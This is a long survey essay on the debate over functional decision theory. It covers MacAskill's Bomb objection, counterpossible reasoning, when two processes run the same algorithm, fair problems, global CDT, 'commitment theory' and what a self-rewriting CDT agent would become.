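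In the best-known thought experiment against FDT, from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if and only if she expected you to take Right. She errs only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. She left a note explaining that she expected you to take Right and so put a bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again.

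FDT recommends taking Left. Let D be the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as burning to death:

| Policy | Average loss before the prediction | Loss once you see the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left even with a bomb in it | D ÷ 10²⁴ | D |
| Take Right if Left has a bomb in it | About $100 | $100 |

Taking Left is the better policy in advance unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. But you can see the bomb, and from your position the only question is whether to burn to death or lose $100.

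MacAskill concludes that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the act with the highest utility if you are certain what situation you are in and what each act would bring. He thinks this should be one of the most basic requirements on a decision theory, since without uncertainty there is no range of possible outcomes to average. He adds that anyone who thinks people should never be completely certain of such things could reword the principle for near-certainty.

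Several people replied that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids Parfit's hitchhiker from paying the driver after reaching town. A MIRI employee who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* gave another example. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin. You win $2 or lose $1, and either of you can back out after the toss. The predictor will pay only if it expects that you would have paid if you had lost. Someone who pays their losses makes $0.50 per bet on average. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs backs out after losing, so the predictor never pays them when they win.

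These examples show that the principle is not neutral, since anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay has already rejected it. But the examples don't show that the principle is false, because followers of causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) have long accepted that the hitchhiker should not pay once safe.

Abram Demski of MIRI gave the fullest reply in the comments on MacAskill's post. He argued that one should judge a policy by its expected utility under the *prior*, the probabilities that define the problem before anyone observes anything. By that measure, Left is far better. Demski compared someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in their favour, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. He also argued that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it, because that process supplies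 the prior.

MacAskill had seen an early version of this reply and thought it proved too much. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. The prior favours avocado, but you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answered that the prior is used to evaluate whole policies. Even under the prior, "take whichever I turn out to like" has a higher expected utility than "always take avocado", and following it means choosing hummus. This answer is correct, and it removes the worry that FDT ignores evidence.

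The gambling comparison is less successful. A gambler who has lost has no decision left to make. To match Bomb, the gambler would need the option of paying $100 to withdraw the stake after seeing the dice. Demski's reply explains why it is good to be someone who would take Left, but not how taking Left would benefit the person already looking at the bomb.

One commenter argued that the case is persuasive largely because its stakes are so extreme. Most people would also refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning them to death, although they take far larger risks to save less money. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If she is wrong 1% of the time, taking Left costs $10 on average and taking Right costs about $100. Taking Left after seeing the fine then looks much less insane, but the disagreement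 remains because it is still $900 worse than taking Right.

### What does the simulation see?

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory (UDT), pointed out in the same discussion that MacAskill does not describe what the simulated person sees. If the simulated person sees no bomb, they take Left, which is free and safe. Anyone who sees a bomb can then infer that the predictor made her extremely rare mistake, and that their response to a bomb had no influence on her prediction. UDT recommends Right in this version, as common sense does.

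If the simulation sees the bomb and the note, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. Dai considered someone who cares only about what happens to *this* self. If she is the simulation, it will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will kill her. She should therefore take Right. UDT can't represent her values because it assigns utilities to complete histories of the world, which don't specify which person she is. It recommends Left because it makes the simulation act for the sake of the real person.

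Dai concluded that this version of Bomb works as an objection to UDT as a theory for humans, who plausibly have such selfish values. He saw no problem for AIs, since giving them such values didn't seem to make sense. Someone replied that even a selfish person would want, before opening her eyes, to commit to taking Left. Dai agreed, but pointed out that she had not in fact committed, and he was not sure how to show that she would be wrong to take Right.

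*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, defends FDT mainly on the ground that the agent can't tell whether she is a simulation. It describes a game in which Omega tosses a coin and puts you in one of two identical rooms. You may take a box, which contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. It makes no sense to ask what you should do if the coin landed tails, because you can't tell whether it did. The post argues that MacAskill makes the same mistake when he describes the agent as taking Left knowing that she will burn, because she may be the simulation, and if the simulation takes Left, the real box will be empty.

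A commenter on the post showed why this can't be the general reason for taking Left. Suppose the predictor works out what you will do by studying your brain, without running a simulation. You then have no reason to think you might be a simulation. But her prediction still depends on your decision function, so FDT still recommends Left. A defender of FDT has to say you should take Left even when you are certain you are real and about to burn.

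Other commenters questioned whether the story is consistent. If someone always did the opposite of the prediction in the note, every note that truthfully reported the prediction would turn out wrong, so the predictor could not both leave a truthful note every time and be wrong only once in 10²⁴ cases. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 post by a published decision theorist, describes a predictor who avoids this problem. This predictor works out what you would do if you found the bomb and the note, then leaves both if you would take Right and neither if you would take Left.

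The post then compares this predictor to a ransomware gang that encrypts a company's data and asks for $100 to restore it. The gang loses money when a victim doesn't pay, so it leaves a company alone if it expects a refusal. It almost never attacks a company that would refuse, but when it misjudges one, that company loses its data. The post accepts this loss as a consequence of a good policy. It concludes that defenders judge the policy rather than the one bad outcome that critics judge, and that the word "rational" does not settle which side is correct.

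The comparison makes FDT's advice look more sensible partly because it restores features that MacAskill removed. A real company that refuses to pay also discourages the next attack and leaves the criminals worse off. In Bomb the predictor is dead, so there is nobody to discourage. MacAskill's objection therefore stands for anyone who thinks a choice must be worth making when it is made. People who would pay Parfit's driver out of loyalty to a good policy have no obvious reason to reject FDT's advice in Bomb, although Dai's selfish simulation shows that they must be clear about whom they want to benefit.

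### Reasoning from a mathematical falsehood

All of this assumes that we can tell what FDT recommends. An agent following FDT must consider what would happen if her decision function had a different output, but a function could no more have a different output than 6,288 + 1,048 could equal 3,159.

Ordinary probability theory breaks down here. Let T be the statement that your function returns "two boxes", and suppose that it actually returns "one box". The rules of arithmetic then imply that T is false, so standard probability gives T a probability of 0. The probability of a full box given T is

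P(full | T) = P(full and T) ÷ P(T) = 0 ÷ 0

which is undefined. Suppose the agent simply sets P(T) to 1 while remaining certain of arithmetic. Arithmetic implies not-T, so P(not-T) is also 1, and the two probabilities add up to 2 when they should add up to 1. She must either doubt some arithmetic or refuse to draw some of its consequences, and FDT has no rule about which.

Yudkowsky and Soares found it reassuring that mathematicians often reason about statements that turn out to be false. Schwarz thinks mathematical practice counts against them. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one and shows that there would then have to be a larger one. Mathematicians accept anything they can derive from the supposition, including a contradiction, and then reject the supposition. MacAskill adds that the laws of nature depend on mathematics, so a world with different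 arithmetic might not even contain atoms.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an FDT agent only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a particular predictor's forecast would change if her algorithm had a different output, and doesn't need to understand impossible suppositions in general. People seem to manage this when they notice that someone is predicting them, so workable rules of thumb must exist. This hope is reasonable for simple cases, but critics ask what would make an answer right when people's rules of thumb disagree.

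Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger who attacked FDT in June 2026, considers an obvious repair. You could ask how much money you would expect to have if you *learned* that the function had a different output, instead of supposing that it does. But this turns FDT into a kind of EDT. Suppose a gene made people likely to two-box and the predictor checked for the gene. Learning that your algorithm takes one box would be evidence that you lack the gene, and you would one-box to get that evidence, which is the reasoning FDT is meant to avoid.

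The blogger then tries counting only what you would learn about other algorithms. A gene isn't an algorithm, so this version gives the right answer in the gene case. It fails if an algorithm checks people for the smoking lesion, damages the health of those who have it and makes them more likely to smoke. You would then abstain, because refusing to smoke would be evidence about that algorithm's output. FDT needs a way to connect algorithms that isn't just the correlation between their outputs, and nobody has given a general one.

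In his comments on MacAskill's post, Demski called the problem serious enough to seem damning if some other theory could avoid it. MIRI's work on logical induction had shown how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements without being certain of everything they imply. But so far it had produced only a form of conditional probability closer in spirit to EDT.

Demski doubted that any theory could avoid the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse CDT of relying on impossible suppositions. They compare a causal theorist who imagines a different act while keeping the decision function fixed to someone who imagines a working calculator displaying 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048.

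This comparison is unconvincing because calculators can malfunction, so a wrong answer on the display is unusual but possible. Schwarz has also denied that causal theorists keep the decision function fixed. Demski's own argument was that physics is mathematics, so supposing a different physical event means supposing a different mathematical fact. Someone objected that a physicist can change the state of a system in a model and calculate what follows. Demski accepted this and withdrew the argument.

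CDT and FDT both need a graph of what depends on what. Judea Pearl has explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for the subjunctive dependence that FDT uses. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. EDT and CDT may still run into difficulties with a program that can prove what it is about to do, since its other options then have a probability of zero. That is a good reason for computer scientists to study the problem, but it does not answer the objection to FDT, which needs an account of subjunctive dependence even to advise an ordinary person in Newcomb's problem.

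### When do two processes run the same algorithm?

Even with a theory of counterpossibles, an FDT agent would have to know which things in the world compute its decision function. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about this. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that prints a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The two run different algorithms if the foreign minus sign means what ours does, but the same algorithm if people in that country use it to mark positive numbers. The calculators' physical properties don't determine which is the case. MacAskill infers that nothing determines whether a predictor is running your algorithm either, and so FDT gives no definite advice.

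*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* offers the most detailed reply. Two functions f and g count as equivalent if some reversible relabelling φ of inputs and outputs turns one into the other:

g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹

For the calculators, φ keeps the sums the same and reverses the sign of the answers. It doesn't matter what anyone intended the minus sign to mean. Likewise, a simulation that outputs "une boîte" when you decide on "one box" still tracks your decision.

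The post builds a theory called p-FDT on this idea. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. She then looks for processes that are probably equivalent to her own decision process, using ordinary methods such as comparing code, testing many inputs and checking a predictor's record with randomised trials. For each one, she finds the policy that would be best if the other process matched hers, and weights the result by the probability that it does. She follows the best of these policies if it beats CDT's recommendation, and otherwise follows CDT.

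Suppose you are sure that the opaque box is empty unless the predictor has simulated you, and let p be the probability that it has. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing, which CDT recommends, is worth $1,000. A follower of p-FDT takes one box whenever p is above 0.1%.

MacAskill also worried that there would be too many equivalences. If some part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as your decision process, then supposing that you decided differently would also mean supposing that the economy was different. Under p-FDT, such an equivalence matters only if you can find it, test it and use it to get something you want, and nobody has found one between a person's brain and the economy. This reply handles accidental matches and the calculators well.

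The post is less helpful when two systems are only somewhat alike. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether changing your algorithm would change your brother's, or whether changing Claude Opus 4.6's would change Claude Opus 4.7's. Testing can show how often two such systems give the same answer, but that is a correlation, and FDT was supposed to depend on something else. The post allows partial equivalences and leaves the agent to judge how likely they are. The agent can then use the theory, but the post doesn't explain what would make those judgements true. The four steps also don't specify whether the agent calculates expected utility before or after she observes her situation, and the advice in Bomb depends on that.

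MacAskill next imagines a predictor who relies only on nationality, where Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. This predictor could easily do better than chance, and so could one who knew your past choices or had painted the transparent box your favourite colour. None of them is running your algorithm, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill argues that most realistic Newcomb problems are like this, and that FDT therefore conflicts with the one-boxing intuition that was supposed to motivate it.

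Most of the forum writers who replied were willing to two-box against the nationality predictor. An English person who takes only one box gets nothing, because the choice doesn't change their nationality. If you know your nationality and the predictor uses nothing else, even EDT recommends two-boxing, because your choice gives you no further evidence about the box. Demski suggested that there might be some weak dependence if, for instance, a fairy tale that a tenth of Scots grew up with influenced their reasoning, but probably not enough to matter. FDT therefore makes no mistake in MacAskill's example, but the example does show that FDT has no single answer to Newcomb's problem as Nozick wrote it, because Nozick never explained how the being makes its predictions.

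MacAskill thinks FDT leads to absurd jumps in its advice. Suppose a series of predictors runs from a simple physical process to a full simulator, each slightly more sophisticated than the last. At some point a tiny change must switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one. Demski and others answered that every theory that picks the best option has such switching points. If a hotel gradually raises its price, for example, at some point you will choose the one next door.

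The hotel example works because the two hotels are almost equally good at the point where you switch. If dependence is all-or-nothing, a tiny change in the predictor in MacAskill's series could make one-boxing hundreds of thousands of dollars better. The objection loses its force if dependence comes in degrees. Under p-FDT, one-boxing and two-boxing are both worth $1,000 at the switching point of 0.1%, so it hardly matters which you choose there. FDT itself does not yet include degrees of dependence.

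### Two predictors who never disagree

Bentham's Bulldog has a newer argument that the predictor's method should not matter. Imagine a gene that indicates with 99.9% accuracy whether someone will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, although taking both boxes does not cause the gene. One predictor tests you for the gene and puts $3,000 in the first box only if you don't have it. The second box holds $1,000. Another predictor simulates you instead, and puts the $3,000 in the first box only if the simulation takes just that box. The simulation is wrong about exactly the same people as the gene test. According to Bentham's Bulldog, FDT recommends taking both boxes if the predictor uses the gene test but only the first box if it uses the simulation, even though the two methods always give the same prediction.

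The blogger finds it obvious that your answer should be the same for both predictors. Suppose both examine you and send a signal, and the first signal to arrive determines what goes in the box. The signals are always identical, so it surely can't matter which arrives first.

But "always give the same prediction" could mean two things. Suppose you carry the gene. If the simulator's prediction would match the gene test's whatever your decision function returned, your decision has no influence on the simulator, and FDT recommends taking two boxes against both predictors. If the simulation does follow your decision function, it would have predicted one-boxing if your function had returned "one box", while the gene test would still have predicted two-boxing. In that case, the two methods give the same prediction for everyone as things are, but their predictions would differ if people decided differently.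 FDT can consistently treat them differently, and it matters which signal comes first.

The argument therefore shows that FDT requires an agent to know a great deal, not that the theory contradicts itself. In the second reading, an agent could not learn which of the two methods responds to her decision from any record of their predictions, however long. She needs to know what a simulator would have predicted if a mathematical function had returned something that it doesn't return. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes experiments to distinguish the methods, for example by looking for cases where the decision changes and the gene does not. But a case in which the methods' predictions differed would break the condition that they always agree.

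### Can anyone define a fair problem?

FDT's supporters can accept some strange verdicts if the theory makes its followers better off. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it appears to do at least as well as CDT and EDT in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem.

Schwarz had objected that "depends" means something different in each theory. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about the dominance argument for two-boxing. The argument holds the prediction fixed while the act changes, which is how alternatives are evaluated in CDT. If you instead hold fixed the link between prediction and decision, one-boxing does better. They conclude that dominance isn't a neutral test, because every theory has its own version of it, and that we should look at how much utility each theory achieves. But measuring the utility achieved has the same problem, because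 one has to decide whether to compare people who face the same boxes or people whose different decisions led to different boxes.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a July 2026 reply to Bentham's Bulldog, tries to define fairness precisely. In a fair problem, predictors can simulate what you do but can't find out which decision theory you follow. You also know everything about the situation in advance, including which simulations of you there might be. The post defends these restrictions by pointing out that the problems they exclude come in pairs with opposite payoffs. For example, Newcomb's Revenge pays people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, while Newcomb's Apology pays people who would one-box there.

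| Problem | FDT gets | CDT gets |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Predictor who rewards followers of CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Predictor who rewards followers of FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If each problem counts as much as its mirror image, the last four rows cancel out and FDT wins because of the first row. This is a good answer to critics who think that a single hostile predictor discredits FDT, but it depends on the equal weights. Schwarz had already observed that the better disposition depends on how common each kind of demon is, and the symmetry between the problems is not evidence of how common they are. A commenter also pointed out that Newcomb's problem is unfair by another reasonable definition, because people end up worse off for choosing the most useful option available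 to them.

An awkward consequence of the rule about full information came out in the comments on the post. Suppose there is a small Newcomb problem with stakes of $1 and $1,000, and a second predictor will pay $1 billion to anyone who would two-box in it. An FDT agent who knows this will two-box in the small problem, in case she is the simulation that determines whether the billion is paid. The post's writer accepted that FDT therefore cannot answer the small problem in isolation. One has to list all the problems the agent might be in and how likely each one is. Yudkowsky and Soares score their cases one at a time, which is legitimate only if no such predictor is likely enough to matter.

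Another commenter argued that the rules also remove the disagreement with CDT, because a causal theorist who might be the simulation has the causal reason to one-box that Scott Aaronson gave. One participant in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) also doubted that FDT is a rival decision theory. The participant argued that people go wrong because they can't formalize problems that contain very accurate predictors, and that standard methods give the right answer once FDT has shown how. This may be true of problems that involve simulations, but it would not satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, who want an agent to one-box even when she knows that she is real.

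Schwarz suggests that people can get much of FDT's practical benefit without the theory. A follower of CDT who is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse blackmailers, and so will seldom be blackmailed. Twins who care about each other will cooperate. If he were designing an agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would build one that follows CDT and cares about other people. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. He also proposes a different test, which compares the theories' results across a wide range of problems, no matter how the agent came to be in them. Selfish followers of CDT generally do better on that test, though he admits he can't prove it is the right one.

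In his comments on MacAskill's post, Demski avoids having to define fairness by representing a decision problem as a one-player game, drawn as a tree of chance events and choices. Such a tree has no place for a predictor who rewards people for their decision theory, so unfair problems can't arise. He can then claim that UDT achieves the highest expected utility according to the prior. He thought the FDT paper "dropped the ball" by not including an example like this. His claim about UDT is precise and true, but it is close to a definition, because UDT tells the agent to pick the policy that is best by the prior.

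A better argument for FDT does not rely on UDT's way of evaluating decisions. Judged by their own standards, CDT and EDT would often advise an agent to use a different theory for later problems, whereas FDT recommends itself. The theory CDT would recommend is not quite FDT, since it would have the agent keep taking both boxes against any predictor who had already examined her. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory that advises its followers to abandon it is a poor candidate for the correct account of rational choice. Some causal theorists accept the result but deny that it is a defect, and Yudkowsky and Soares count James Joyce among them.

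## Are the two groups answering the same question?

Several people who know both literatures think philosophers and forum writers are partly answering different questions. They suggest that philosophers ask which act is rational in a given situation, while forum writers ask what kind of agent it is best to be or to build. If so, the two groups could give different answers without contradicting each other, just as Parfit could say that it is rational to take a drug that makes you irrational.

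### Judging acts and judging people

MacAskill gives the most careful version of this diagnosis in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, using two distinctions from moral philosophy. One is between a *criterion of rightness*, which is what makes an act right, and a *decision procedure*, which is the method someone uses to choose. In chess, the goal is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. Good players use rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early.

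Similarly, utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. But someone who calculates this before every act may seem to treat other people as tools, and so do less good than someone who keeps promises and is kind to friends. A person could even act rightly by the utilitarian standard all her life without having heard of utilitarianism.

The other distinction concerns what a theory evaluates, which MacAskill calls its *evaluative focal point*. A theory can evaluate acts, rules, motives or characters, and it can evaluate one by way of another. Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, for example, counts an act as right if it follows the set of rules with the best consequences, even when a different act would have had better consequences.

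MacAskill couldn't tell what functional decision theory (FDT) was supposed to evaluate. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes write that agents who follow FDT get more utility, and sometimes that these agents would do better on average if they faced the same problem repeatedly. MacAskill thinks they are usually asking which procedure would earn an agent the most utility over a lifetime. If so, he says, FDT is "not playing the same game" as causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), which philosophers propose as criteria for judging acts.

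He also doubts that FDT is the best procedure. No human brain could do the calculations that FDT, CDT or EDT requires, so people are better off with rules of thumb. The best procedure also depends on what the world is like. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, you would want your child to follow another theory.

MacAskill's alternative is "global" CDT, which applies the same standard to everything. The right act, character, rule or motive is the one with the best expected effects.

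### At the cash machine

Parfit's hitchhiker shows how this works. Suppose your life is worth $1,000,000 to you and the driver wants $1,000 once you reach town. He can tell from your face, with 99% accuracy, whether you will pay. You are now at a cash machine in town. Nobody will find out whether you paid, and you will never need another lift.

| What global CDT judges | Paying, or being someone who pays | Not paying, or being someone who doesn't | Better option |
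|---|---|---|---|
| The act, at the cash machine | −$1,000 | $0 | Not paying |
| The disposition, before the driver sees your face | 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 | 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 | Being a payer |

Paying is therefore irrational, even though the disposition that leads to it is rational. MacAskill doesn't like the phrase "rational irrationality" for this, because no single thing is both rational and irrational.

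However, whether being a payer is the right disposition under global CDT depends on when you judge it. Suppose you find a pill at the cash machine that would turn you into someone who doesn't pay. The driver has already read your face, so the pill would save you $1,000 and do you no harm. Being a payer is then no longer the right disposition under global CDT. But the disposition is worth keeping if the chance of being stranded again is above about 0.1%, because it makes you $979,010 better off each time you're stranded.

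According to FDT, paying is the right act even if you will never be stranded again. A supporter of FDT and a follower of global CDT who has trained herself to pay will both hand over the money, and will disagree only about whether doing so was rational.

### What is decision theory for?

In an interview, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that philosophers and forum writers are each divided among themselves over whether to consider only the effects of an act or everything correlated with it. The clearer difference between the groups is whether an agent should be updateless, as in Dai's theory. Christiano thinks this disagreement is largely about what the project of decision theory is and how to use words like "right". People who build AI want to know how a machine should make decisions, and he doesn't think causal theorists would tell them to build in CDT, since doing so would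 have bad effects.

Garfinkel (2019), in *Realism and Rationality*, makes a similar diagnosis but is more critical of the forums. He thinks that forum writers switch between treating a decision theory as a claim about what people should do and treating it as an algorithm. You can test how well an algorithm performs, but he doesn't think a claim about what people should do can perform well or badly. Causal theorists already know that people who always follow CDT's advice leave Newcomb's problem with less money. They wouldn't recommend an algorithm that always follows CDT's advice for a machine that will face many such problems and can't rewrite itself.

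Garfinkel also notes that many people on LessWrong call themselves anti-realists, meaning they deny that there are facts about what anyone should do. If they are right, no decision theory is correct, including FDT. He compares them to atheists who eagerly follow debates about which god is the true one. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a post he cites, accepts this implication and denies that there is a well-defined fact about which decision theory is better.

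The advice to do whatever wins doesn't settle whether someone should take a gamble. Garfinkel tests it on a man near death who cares only about pleasure and pain. The man can accept a year of certain torture in return for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. The lollipop makes the gamble's expected value slightly positive. Someone who maximizes expected value will say that he should accept, while someone who thinks it is rational to avoid such risks will disagree. Telling him to do what wins doesn't help, because he might win or lose. Telling him to do what wins on average assumes that he should maximize expected value.

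A commenter on Garfinkel's post was less troubled by anti-realism, because everyday concepts often turn out to cover two things that usually go together. A compass is a good guide to north in most places, but in Greenland it becomes obvious that the magnetic pole and the pole of the earth's rotation are different places. "Rational" may be a similar concept. In most of life, the best act is also what the best kind of agent would do. In Newcomblike problems the two differ, and there may be no fact about which one "rational" refers to.

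### "Commitment theory"

In July 2026 a forum writer proposed ending the argument by renaming the forum's work "commitment theory", the study of which commitments an agent should make, instead of calling it decision theory. Suppose a near-perfect predictor will blackmail you for $100 only if it expects you to pay. Everyone agrees that you should commit to refusing if you can do so in time. The writer therefore invites readers to make one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who makes this commitment will refuse the blackmailer and pay Parfit's driver, as an FDT agent would. She can still call these acts irrational and say she does them out of loyalty to her past self.

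The writer thinks it is a tautology that this commitment is worth making, but whether it is worth making depends on when you judge it. The general commitment also covers people who have already predicted you, and a causal theorist has no reason to include them, because committing today can't influence their predictions. The writer answers that this hardly matters for human beings, since nobody has ever predicted them accurately enough for the difference to show, and that seems right.

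The new name makes the forum's advice sound less strange. It also drops the claim that philosophers find hardest to accept, that it can be rational to choose an act you know is worse for you, but FDT's developers want to keep that claim.

### More than useful irrationality

In 2008 Yudkowsky told readers to change their idea of what is reasonable if it left them with less money. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a theory of rational choice. They argue that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows it, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory from their children.

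MacAskill replies that your hopes for your daughter depend on what you know. If you don't know what is in her opaque box, you hope to hear that she takes only that box. If you have looked inside, you hope that she takes both, because she will get $1,000 more whatever you saw. Imagining a daughter therefore gives each side a new way to make its case but doesn't help decide between them.

*Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, published on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects, denies that the forum theories are about "useful irrationality". "Logical decision theory" is Arbital's name for the family of theories that includes FDT. The *Introduction* argues that a causal theorist needs two subjects, the study of rational decisions and the study of the complicated, irrational algorithm that a rational agent would force its future self to run. Logical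 decision theory needs only one, because its followers want to choose by the same rule now and later.

In Arbital's example, a causal decision theorist knows at 7 a.m. that Omega will examine her at 7:30. She pays an assistant $100 to stand by and threaten to shoot her unless she leaves the $1,000 box behind. At 8 a.m., with the boxes in front of her, she unexpectedly gets the chance to send the assistant away for another $100. Although she believes that Omega foresaw this and left the other box empty, she pays, and so has spent $200 setting up the threat and then removing it.

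It is a real weakness of causal decision theory (CDT) that its followers can want to abandon it, but a theory isn't correct just because its followers never want to abandon it. Arbital admits that an "Alphabetical Decision Theory", which always picks the first option in alphabetical order, would also recommend itself, because its name comes before its rivals' names. Arbital's case for logical decision theory therefore also relies on the claim that the theory's followers end up richer, and causal theorists dispute that this is the right test.

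MacAskill's distinctions also suggest that FDT is a rival to CDT. He describes Yudkowsky and Soares as giving an *indirect* account of which acts are right, which judges an act by whether it fits the best procedure. Hooker's theory is indirect too, and it competes with the utilitarian view that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. If breaking a certain promise is right under one theory and wrong under the other, they can't both be correct. CDT and FDT conflict in the same way over paying at the cash machine. In an online exchange in November 2019, a defender of MIRI's work said that its researchers cared mainly about the criterion of rightness. According to this defender, they called the theory "functional" because it is about what an agent's decisions are, not the steps that produce them.

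The diagnosis is more accurate about the arguments for FDT than about the theory. Many of these arguments show that being an FDT agent is beneficial. Showing that each of such an agent's acts is right takes a further argument, and philosophers who accept Parfit's distinction think this step fails.

### Can global CDT replace FDT?

MacAskill thinks global CDT can give forum writers "everything we want", but it differs from their theories in more than its use of the word "rational". In the prisoner's dilemma, he says, defecting is the right act, but you should be a cooperative person if you will play repeatedly or if other people can tell what you are like. But suppose an exact copy of you already exists, each of you will choose once, and nobody is watching. Being cooperative has no good effects in this case, so under global CDT you should defect and also be the kind of person who defects.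 Under EDT and FDT, you should cooperate. The disagreement is about whether your copy's choice counts as a result of yours, and you can't settle it by judging acts and dispositions separately.

The writer who proposed "commitment theory" gives another case, a version of Nesov's counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin toss. You first hear about the game when Omega tells you that the digit is odd and asks for your $100. Updateless decision theory (UDT) still recommends paying, because you judge the policy from starting beliefs that give odd and even equal chances. Under global CDT, you shouldn't pay or be someone who pays. You know that the digit is odd and could never have been even, so being willing to pay can't benefit you.

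The writer is right that global CDT gives a different answer here, but the reason has more to do with timing than determinism. An ordinary coin would give the same result once you had seen it land tails. A deterministic coin only rules out the thought that you are helping another version of yourself in a world where the coin landed the other way. If you had thought about such games in advance, global CDT could have recommended becoming someone who pays, as long as that could still influence Omega. It would also recommend that you stop being that person once you learned that the digit was odd. A causal theorist won't see this as a failure, since on her view you should keep the $100.

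### What would a CDT agent turn itself into?

A CDT agent that could rewrite itself would not become an FDT agent. If it did, the dispute would matter less for AI. In an example on Arbital, an agent starts out with CDT. At 7 a.m. it becomes able to rewrite its own program, and at 9 a.m. it faces Newcomb's problem.

An agent writing its own program at 7 a.m. writes one that takes only one box if Omega is going to scan it at 8. If Omega already scanned it at 6, nothing the agent writes can affect the prediction, so it writes a program that takes both boxes.

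Omega knows just as much about the agent in the 6 a.m. case. It can work out from the earlier scan what the agent will write at 7, so it correctly predicts two-boxing and leaves the box empty. The agent ignores the connection between its rewriting and the prediction because the rewriting doesn't cause the prediction.

Forum writers call the resulting program "Son-of-CDT". It differs from FDT as follows:

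| Situation after 7 a.m. | Son-of-CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, Omega scanned the agent at 8 a.m. | One box | One box |
| Newcomb's problem, Omega scanned the agent at 6 a.m. | Both boxes | One box |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy made at 8 a.m. | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy made at 6 a.m. | Defect | Cooperate |

The copy made at 6 a.m. also rewrites itself at 7 and ends up with an identical program. The two still defect against each other because neither one's rewriting caused the other's.

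According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, a Son-of-CDT agent acts as if it controls whatever is logically correlated with its actions and is also an effect of its own creation. This is more accurate than the summary in Arbital's introduction, which has the agent follow logical decision theory about correlations that formed after 7 a.m. and CDT about earlier ones. Suppose two agents separately read the same books after 7 a.m. and come to think alike. Neither one's new program made the other think that way, so a CDT agent would have had no reason to write a program that cooperates in this case.

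Further rewriting doesn't bring the agent any closer to FDT. If it builds a successor, the successor will also take predictions made before the first rewrite as fixed, because Son-of-CDT gives the agent no reason to change this.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) includes an example of how expensive this can be, called Retro Blackmail. An honest researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI. He can release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. The AI can rewrite itself after he gets the code but before he decides whether to release the virus. He won't see the new program, but he accounts for a possible rewrite when predicting whether the AI will pay.

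Let q be the probability that the researcher releases the virus. Under CDT, the AI can't change q by rewriting itself, so it expects to lose q × $100 million if its new program pays and q × $150 million if its new program refuses. So it makes sure it will pay. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects his money. If the AI had followed FDT, it would have refused, and a researcher who predicted that would have left it alone.

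Old predictions are a more realistic problem for an AI than for a person, because its builders may still have its original program. Soares and Fallenstein also imagine an AI whose programmers know its inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. The writer who proposed "commitment theory" could set such cases aside for people, but an AI designer can't do so as easily.

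### Without the word "rational"

In one LessWrong discussion, a user suggested explaining the debate to a foreigner who has never heard the word "rational". This removes some of the disagreement, because both sides would tell the foreigner that payers are more likely to be rescued from the desert, that paying at the cash machine leaves you $1,000 poorer than not paying, and that you should become a payer beforehand if you can.

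But suppose the foreigner is the person at the cash machine and hasn't yet decided what to do. A causal theorist would advise keeping the money, and a supporter of FDT would advise paying. They would also give different advice to someone playing against an existing copy, and to an AI rewriting itself in Retro Blackmail. They agree about what happens to each kind of agent but disagree about what to do.

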